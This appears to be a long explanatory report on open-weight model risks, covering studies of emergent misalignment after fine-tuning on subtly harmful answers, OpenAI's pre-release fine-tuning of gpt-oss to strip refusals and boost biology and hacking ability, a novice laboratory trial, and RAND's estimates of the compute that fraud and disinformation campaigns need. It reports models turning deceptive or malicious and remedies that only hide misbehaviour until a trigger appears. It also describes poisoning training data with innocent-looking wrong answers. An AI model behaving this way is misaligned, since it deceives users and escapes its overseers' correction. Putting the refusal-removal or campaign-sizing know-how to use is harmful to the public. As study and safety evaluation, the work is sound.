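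Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones. This makes reading through a dataset before training a less reliable safeguard, because a reviewer is much more likely to notice advice never to see a doctor than a plausible answer with a wrong detail.

In the best replication in small models, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to the eight questions were then misaligned. After training on good answers in the same subjects, the rate never exceeded 0.42 per cent. The largest model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, had the highest rate in the medical and legal tests, but the rates of the other three did not follow the order of their sizes.

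A wider comparison found no clear relation to size either. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They replaced the eight questions with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out items on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they measured how much of the available room for deterioration the model had used up:

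$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 10 to 28 per cent gives 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 0.2. The table shows the averages over all datasets and behaviours, and the change in general ability.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
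| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 | −1.7 |

Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since some of the tests count a wrong answer as bad behaviour. Qwen3.8 looks almost immune, but Domingues and colleagues suggest this is because three-quarters of its layers use an unusual design, and the adapters left an important part of those layers untouched. Changing all the weights might give a different result. Gemma 4's low score has no such explanation, although it still became noticeably more deceptive.

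The same study weakens the best-known version of the finding. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight original questions. The larger test still found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which the original questions missed. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so small differences between models are unreliable. Still, training on insecure code won't necessarily make a given model malicious, and a clean result on the eight questions doesn't show that the model is unchanged.

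### A stronger persona or weaker safety training?

Wang and colleagues explain the spread through personas. In pretraining, a model reads text by and about all sorts of people, and it learns to continue each kind of text in character. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant, but the other characters remain available. A simplified model treats the probability of an answer as a mixture:

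$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k s_k \, P_k(y \mid x)$$

$P_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that persona $k$ would give answer $y$ to request $x$, and $s_k$ is that persona's share in the mixture. Suppose a malicious persona has a share of 1 per cent and would plant a flaw in someone's code half the time, while the helpful assistant would do so once in 1,000 times. By Bayes' rule, a single flawed answer raises the malicious persona's share to 83 per cent. Fine-tuning changes the shares in much smaller steps but in the same direction, because a larger share for the malicious persona makes the flawed answers more probable and so lowers the loss. The larger share also affects answers on unrelated subjects, such as how to get rich or who should rule the world. If the user asked for flawed code to use in a class, the helpful assistant would be just as likely to supply it, so the example would not change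 the shares, which fits the result of the teaching control.

Wang and colleagues found the evidence inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad data, then turned these up or down to see which affected the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Turning up this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

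Vetter and colleagues got similar results in their four open-weight models. One feature in Gemma 3, which responds to attempts to make a chatbot play an evil character, raised the misalignment rate to 62 per cent without any harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where they were tested, so the result is not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

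Giordani proposes a simpler explanation, in which fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the earlier safety training and the base model's behaviour comes back. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model and a chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. The base and insecure versions gave similarly high probabilities to a hostile answer, while the chat model gave it a very low one. He also measured how safety training had shifted the model's internal activity, and found that the insecure version had moved back towards the base model in the deeper layers.

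These results fit the persona explanation about as well as they fit Giordani's own explanation. If the malicious personas come from pretraining, the base model has them too, and a model in which one of them has grown stronger may well resemble the base model on hostile text. His measure of drift also records movement only along the line between the base and chat models, so a change in some other direction would not show up.

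Starting with a model that never had safety training is a more informative test. If emergent misalignment is only the loss of that training, such a model should be misaligned from the start, and bad data should add little. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse. It initially scored 7 per cent for misalignment because of a few narrow problems. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned to a similar degree as the ordinary version did. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the erosion theory, but the bad data could still have eroded the model's training to be a helpful assistant.

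OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* followed up this possibility by examining features that bad advice had made less active. One of them responds most strongly at the start of the assistant's answer. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the fine-tuned models, so something protective had weakened. But turning down many of the protective features in the original GPT-4o did little to make it misaligned, whereas the persona features could both cause misalignment and reduce it. The weakening of protective features therefore seems to contribute to misalignment, but is probably not enough to cause it alone.

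Another test would be to ask the base model the same questions. Erosion alone should not make a fine-tuned model much worse than its base model, so if it were much worse, the bad data would have to be the cause.

### Problems with a single evil persona

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Some versions behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but still identified as aligned AI systems. This inconsistency makes it hard to believe that the model simply switches to an evil character.

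Costa and Vicente suggest that the model's ability to play distinct characters also deteriorates. They had models answer a questionnaire on moral values in the role of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent, and gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again as the same character. Secure code also raised the share of extreme ratings, to 48 per cent, so a good part of this deterioration comes from fine-tuning itself.

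In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread follows from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal response to 822 ordinary user questions and measured how far each response lay from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted how the answers ranked. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best results, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. When they instead instructed the original model to act evil, distance made no difference. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's behaviour less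 evenly than a general change of character would.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

The format of the training data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in another format while keeping their content, such as by turning bad medical advice into computer code, and the misalignment rate fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also found that medical and financial advice changed a model's internals in much the same way, but insecure code changed them differently. When they took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the medical model got worse.

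This helps reconcile Li's results with Vetter's. Vetter and colleagues found the same kinds of persona feature across all their models, but all their datasets consisted of questions with subtly harmful answers, and Li and colleagues would also expect such similar datasets to have similar effects. The persona features clearly influence behaviour, but the newer work casts doubt on whether one feature, or one character, accounts for every case. The practical lesson for someone testing a fine-tuned model is to start with questions that resemble the training data in form, even if they are about another subject.

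### How much good data reverses it

Reversing the misalignment took far less data than causing it. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it again on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5 per cent after the same number of updates.

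Retraining reduced every kind of misaligned behaviour on a broader set of tests, but some had not returned to their original level by the end. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject can evidently stop the broader misalignment while leaving more of the insecure coding in place.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a further reason for caution. They alternated between risky and safe financial advice when training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model's behaviour, and it stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared and the model could become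 misaligned again. Length may not explain OpenAI's result, which used different data and a different model, but 120 examples can't be relied on to correct a model.

Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some remedies hid the problem, so the model passed the standard tests and misbehaved only when triggered by a particular context.

### Poor data and bad intentions

Emergent misalignment matters for open-weight models because someone who means no harm could cause it. A small company might fine-tune a model for its field on thousands of unchecked answers, then test it only on the company's usual tasks.

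A large share of the data would have to be bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment became visible with 25 per cent subtly wrong answers in the health data, or 1,500 in a dataset of 6,000. In the code data, 75 per cent insecure answers produced only a mild form. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5 per cent bad data, before any change appeared on the test questions, so a check on internal features might give an early warning. Vetter and colleagues found suitable sparse autoencoders already published for all four of their open-weight models, but a small company is unlikely to have someone who can use them.

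Where the text comes from also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful persona features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did change behaviour. The accident is therefore most plausible when a developer trains on answers from another model, which is cheap and common. (A teacher model's outputs can pass on traits even when the text looks harmless, a problem that belongs with distillation.)

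The effect is less useful to criminals. Someone who wants help with fraud needs a model that complies every time, and fine-tuning on a few openly harmful examples achieves that more directly. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests that TamperBench uses, and saw no strong change. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers changed the least.

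Deliberate misuse is still possible. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could slip wrong but innocent-looking answers into data that somebody else will use for training, and that filters for openly malicious text might miss them. A developer could then fine-tune a model on that data without any harmful purpose, putting at risk people who ask it an ordinary question about their health or money and believe the answer.

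## gpt-oss: OpenAI trains its own open model for harm before release

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger of a release by measuring how frequently the model refuses unsafe requests, but the result holds only for unaltered copies. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The model scored about zero because it always refused. After harmful fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

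OpenAI did this fine-tuning itself before it published the weights. It trained a near-final version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, compared the results with other models, and kept the altered versions private. OpenAI published the study on 5 August 2025 and said the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

The reasoning behind such a test fits in one line. Let $C(\theta)$ be the dangerous ability of a model with weights $\theta$:

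$$C(\theta_0) \;\le\; \max_{\theta\in\mathcal{T}} C(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta\in\mathcal{A}} C(\theta)$$

$\theta_0$ is the released model, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of versions the developer tries (including the original), and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of versions attackers could produce, which should include all of $\mathcal{T}$. An ordinary safety test measures the quantity on the left, and harmful fine-tuning by the developer measures the one in the middle, but the risk depends on the one on the right.

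*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind as giving a tighter upper bound on what someone could extract from the weights. The result is strictly still a lower bound, because a better attacker might find a more dangerous version. How reassuring it is depends on how hard the developer tried to make the model dangerous.

### The assumed attacker and the training

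OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its own most effective training methods. It noted that collecting some of the data took more expertise than a novice has.

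Few people fit that description, but Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can run an altered model once a professional team has published it.

The first kind of training removed refusals through an added stage of reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0 per cent, and the model kept its ability on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Experiments on Llama 2 and its successors had similar results, but here OpenAI was removing its own latest safety training.

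The second kind was meant to add ability. For biology, OpenAI collected public and in-house questions, added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and trained the model to search the web while it worked. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles that end when the player finds a hidden piece of text. The company blocked websites that contained the solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

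OpenAI compared the altered model with three open-weight rivals from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's own o3, and the biology tests used a version of o3 that does not refuse. OpenAI chose o3 because it had already judged it to be below "High", a level in its internal risk rules. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, it would therefore probably be below High too.

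OpenAI did all the harmful fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, so the results are only indirect evidence about gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a personal computer. The smaller model is less capable, though, and would be unlikely to do better after the same training.

### Biology: close to o3, slightly ahead of open rivals

OpenAI ran four main biology tests. Most used harmless questions that stand in for difficult steps in making a biological weapon.

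| Test | Human expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
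| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better |

The altered model answered written questions well but fell short of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had built training data specifically for that weakness. The troubleshooting test is probably the hardest of the four to pass by recall, because it uses procedures that were not available online. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves, then described what went wrong when someone performed a step badly.

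SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. In its summary of the study, OpenAI says the altered model underperforms o3, which is a little more reassuring than SecureBio's tests justify.

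Experts average 22 per cent on SecureBio's virology test, but that figure can't be compared directly with the models' scores because it is for the original version, which includes laboratory photographs. The gpt-oss models cannot process images, so OpenAI gave every model 101 questions that did not require them.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The harmful fine-tuning therefore mostly gave access to knowledge that was already in the model or on the internet. Having several copies of the model answer a question and taking the most common answer did not help further.

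OpenAI also tested whether filtering gpt-oss's pretraining data had made a difference. It had removed some hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. For comparison, it took o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such halving, and trained it in the same way to stop refusing. The two models scored similarly in biology, so the halving had little visible effect. However, the models also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show what stricter filtering would do. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers have cited filtering as a reason why publishing weights is acceptable. AISI found that filtering worked in protein models but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

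### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

Training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles raised its score on the professional-level ones by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks that required them to chain several steps. No model completed any of them without hints.

The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Web browsing contributed little. The trained model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on approaches that were working, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on these general skills, so a few hundred more puzzles added little.

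Other methods gave at most four percentage points. An attacker can also simply try again, and OpenAI estimated how far that would go with a formula for the percentage of puzzles solved within $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If $p$ were 0.2 and attempts were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1 and seven attempts would be enough to exceed a 75 per cent chance of success. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, it would take 39. From a fit to its actual results, OpenAI estimated that solving 75 per cent of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts. That many attempts could be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machine, but would deter someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

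These results have become outdated faster than the ones in biology. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the best models still struggled to carry out complex attacks from start to finish. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot was worried enough about its newest open model to remove hacking-related data from its training.

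### Was the marginal risk small?

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, even the altered model was roughly level with o3 or below it, and so probably below High. Second, other open-weight models already came close to gpt-oss. In comparisons without browsing, another open model scored at or near the released version's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

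OpenAI gave gpt-oss expensive harmful fine-tuning but compared it with open rivals that had received none. This unequal comparison strengthens the argument that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. If the same training would also have improved the rivals, whose weights were already public, then they could be made more dangerous than their scores suggested, and gpt-oss added even less to what attackers already had.

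Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. OpenAI acknowledges that two models with equal scores could differ in how cheaply people can run or fine-tune them. This matters a great deal for small models. If a new release only matches an older model's scores but runs on a laptop instead of a rack of servers, comparing scores would show no marginal risk, although far more people could now misuse it.

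The comparison with o3 also leaves out monitoring. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. Even if the two versions give equally good answers, the company running a closed model may notice the attempt. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using its closed Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because open weights rule out such monitoring. On that view, matching o3's ability is not enough to give an open model o3's risk rating.

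A more serious problem is the one that Bengio and colleagues raise, that small additions accumulate. Let $C_0$ be the worst-case ability of the best open model today, and let $\Delta_n$ be the amount that the $n$th release adds to the previous best. After $N$ releases the level is

$$C_N = C_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta_n$$

If everyone accepts any release that adds less than 3 points, ten releases can add almost 30 points without any of them failing the test. OpenAI warned that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond without any clear jump, so developers should consider absolute risk too.

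The absolute part of the argument does not have this flaw, but it did not hold for long. OpenAI had already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology in July 2025, and it expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the American research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, describes tests of several open-weight models. Her team found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. A developer releasing one of the strongest open models in late 2026 could perhaps still argue that it adds little to what other open models already offer, but it would be much harder to argue that the model is harmless because it falls short of o3.

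The decision to release a model also depends on its benefits, which the gpt-oss study did not try to measure. More than 70 companies stressed one such benefit, help to defenders, in a July 2026 letter quoted by CBS News. Benefits might justify a release even if its marginal risk were more than small.

### Novices in a real laboratory

OpenAI's biology scores come from written answers. A randomised trial run in the same summer shows that such answers may relate only loosely to practical success. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no technical instruction.

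The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The models' safety classifiers were off, but nobody had fine-tuned the models for the purpose. The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in research.

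Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

The AI models seem to have helped somewhat. In the AI group 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

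Records of the participants' work suggest why strong benchmark results did not carry over to the lab. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing these errors. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells without contaminating them.

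OpenAI defines High in biology by the help a model gives to novices, and this trial comes closer than any written test to measuring that help. Its main result is consistent with the judgement that o3 was below High, but does not prove it, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and cite OpenAI's study as an example of one. Their participants were beginners using unaltered models, whereas OpenAI considered a skilled attacker with a specially trained model. Someone who can spot a wrong sequence might get much more out of the same model, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

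In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require anyone to join them into one continuous project. RAND describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. RAND also stresses that the whole path is hard to test. A high score from an altered model is therefore a reason to examine the model's release more closely, but it is weak evidence of how likely an attack is.

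### Which releases in 2026 came with a similar test?

Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests under harmful fine-tuning to become "a necessary step for open-weight release". Their framework has some authority because Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote it jointly with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Its requirements are heaviest for models more capable than the best closed ones, while models well below that level need only simplified checks. Most small models would get the simplified checks, even though more people can run them than larger models.

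Announcements of open models in 2026 mention safety testing more readily than they describe this kind of test:

- **GLM-5.3**, from Z.AI, came out in stages. Selected security partners examined it under controlled conditions, access through Z.AI's servers followed, and the company published the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a model of careful release, but their account of it does not mention harmful fine-tuning.
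- **Muse Glimmer**, from Meta, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics chip. Meta said that it had evaluated the model before release under its own safety framework for open-weight models, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026).
- **Kimi K3.1 Pro**, from Moonshot, scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified these figures. They measure the effect of removing data, and an attacker's further training could change them.

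None of these announcements shows whether the developer trained its model for harm before release. Moonshot's testing of Kimi comes closest to OpenAI's approach because it measured a more dangerous version alongside the one Moonshot meant to publish.

OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra was tested more thoroughly before its launch in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) covers several variants, including one with no biological safeguards. An early variant with only the external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The developer of an open-weight model can fix such a problem in every copy only before publishing the weights.

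Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer used that time well. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, observed in July 2026 that developers measure safety in private, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish the results. It proposed that developers test how hard a model's refusals are to remove before they release its weights. Most models would probably fail such a test, so it would reveal less than OpenAI's measurements of what gpt-oss could do once it had stopped refusing.

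## RAND's survey of 5,000 models: capability moves onto personal computers

The open model that OpenAI trained for harm, gpt-oss-120b, takes up about 60 gigabytes even with its weights heavily rounded, which is more memory than most personal computers have. This memory requirement will stop protecting anyone once much smaller models become as capable. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND collected test results for more than 5,000 open-weight language models and found that the model size needed to reach one fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also estimated how much computing power a criminal would need for several kinds of fraud, disinformation and deepfake campaigns, and concluded that consumer hardware could easily handle nearly all of them.

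### A tenfold fall in a year

Puri took the results from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as following instructions, mathematics, reasoning and graduate-level science. For each date, he found the models whose average beat a chosen score and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes, meaning a quarter of those models were that size or smaller.

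He did this for averages of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 per cent, and the size fell substantially at every level. The tenfold figure is for 35 per cent. Puri fitted exponential curves to the data, and for a tenfold fall each year the curve is

$$S(t) = S_0 \times 10^{-t}$$

where $S_0$ is the starting size and $t$ is the time in years. At that rate the size halves every 3.6 months, and a score that once took 70 billion parameters takes 7 billion a year later. Models of a fixed size also improved. Meta's Llama models gained at every size and ended up close together, at about 45 per cent.

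The exact rate is uncertain because the 25th percentile depends on how many models of each size people upload. Suppose four models with 70 billion parameters beat the average, and then someone uploads a 7-billion-parameter model that beats it too. The smallest model to beat the average is now ten times smaller, but the 25th percentile is still 70 billion. It drops to 7 billion only after people upload a few more 7-billion-parameter models that beat the average.

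The data are also old for this field. The best average on the leaderboard was 52 per cent, and Puri consulted many of his online sources in May 2025, so the year he describes probably ended around then.

A high score does not guarantee a useful model either. Puri acknowledges that many people suspect developers of fitting their models to the tests. He found similar falls on each test separately, so one leaked test cannot explain the trend, but developers could have fitted their models to all six. None of the six tests measures whether a model can help with a crime.

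### Which models fit on a personal computer

Whether a model fits on a computer depends mainly on how much memory its weights need. There are eight bits in a byte, so

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| 3 trillion | 6 TB | 1.5 TB |

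Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming chip, has 32 gigabytes of memory, according to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). A model with 30 billion parameters fits on it at 4 bits per parameter but not at 16. A model with 3 trillion parameters would need 47 such chips to hold its weights, even at 4 bits. Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its weights take up, because it also needs room for the text it is working on.

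Puri, too, counts a model as small if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, adds to the trend he measured by reducing memory further. If a benchmark score once took a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and now takes a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the memory needed has fallen from 140 gigabytes to 3.5.

Speed also depends on how many of its weights a model uses for each token, and many recent models use only some of them. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The computer still has to hold all 30 billion in memory, but it does only about a tenth of the calculation that using all of them would require, so the model can run reasonably fast on a modest machine.

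### Four campaigns on one chip

Puri estimated what a criminal would need by starting from real cases and working out what it would take to produce the same volume of material with AI models.

| Campaign | Real case | What the models produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted e-mail fraud | Thieves posing as staff took over $46 million from the company Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 e-mails | 15–30 days |
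| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams that imitate a relative | One spoken reply in a live call | 1–2 seconds |
| Sexual deepfakes | People downloaded the DeepNude app over 95,000 times in its first week in 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

He measured how much calculation and memory traffic popular text, image and speech models needed on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. He then ran simulations that varied the number of items, their length and the size of the language model (2 to 30 billion parameters). He multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for extra work, such as researching the victims, and divided the lower ones by ten to allow for more efficient software.

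A single V100 or M2 Ultra, a chip that Apple puts in desktop computers, could handle most of the estimated range for each campaign. American export rules restricted neither chip. Ten V100s would cover the highest estimate for every campaign, and Puri found that a buyer could get them second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

A rough calculation for the disinformation campaign shows why so little is enough. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, one multiplication and one addition, so the total is

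$$F = 2 \times n \times N \times k$$

for a model with $n$ parameters that writes $N$ posts of $k$ tokens each. With 2 billion parameters and 50,000 posts of 50 tokens, that is 10,000 trillion operations. With 30 billion parameters and 100,000 posts of 100 tokens, it is 600,000 trillion. Even the larger campaign needs only 10 million tokens. Spread over 15 days, that is about eight tokens a second, slightly faster than most people read.

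Puri did not count the computation needed to remove a model's refusals, but including it would hardly change the result. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as generating text. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 4,000 trillion operations, fewer than the smallest version of the disinformation campaign requires.

The live phone call involves very little text, but the work can't be spread over several weeks. The computer has to transcribe the victim's words, write a reply and speak it within a second or two.

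### Can small models do the work?

Puri's simulations show that computing power would not stop these campaigns. They do not show that a small model's output would be good enough to make them succeed, and he says that this remains unproven. He cites several experiments that make it plausible:

- Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and matched many larger models.
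- In a 2023 experiment, people shown images from a small face generator identified the fakes only about 60 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing.
- Another group found in 2024 that people also detected synthetic speech from small open models only about 60 per cent of the time.

The evidence on targeted e-mail fraud is less direct, because the researchers who found AI-written e-mails as persuasive as ones by human experts used Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri argues that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, but a model that wins such votes may still be worse at deceiving people by e-mail.

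The real cases also show a gap in the argument. The thieves who stole $46 million from Ubiquiti in 2015 had no modern language model, and neither did the people behind the Brexit accounts. The work of writing a few thousand e-mails was evidently not what kept other criminals from stealing as much. In the simulation, Puri assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's e-mail accounts, and getting that access may well be the hardest part.

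AI would mainly save labour. A single fraudster could write individual e-mails to 1,000 employees and keep up all the resulting conversations, in a language the fraudster doesn't speak. That could make many smaller frauds worth attempting, which is a more realistic worry than a repeat of the Ubiquiti case.

### Why lowering compute thresholds is difficult

Governments use computing power as a rough measure of danger. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at $10^{25}$ training operations, and American export controls restrict sales of the most powerful chips. The small models in Puri's study fall below the EU's threshold and can run on chips that the export controls do not cover.

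Some much larger open models are below the threshold too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ for gpt-oss-120b.

Puri argues that lowering the limits would hurt ordinary users, because many legitimate businesses and laboratories need more computing than the campaigns do. To support this, he estimated the total computing for five common workloads. The last row of the table gives the disinformation campaign for comparison, using the rough calculation above.

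| Workload | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day's e-mail for 1,000 employees | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10,000–100,000 |
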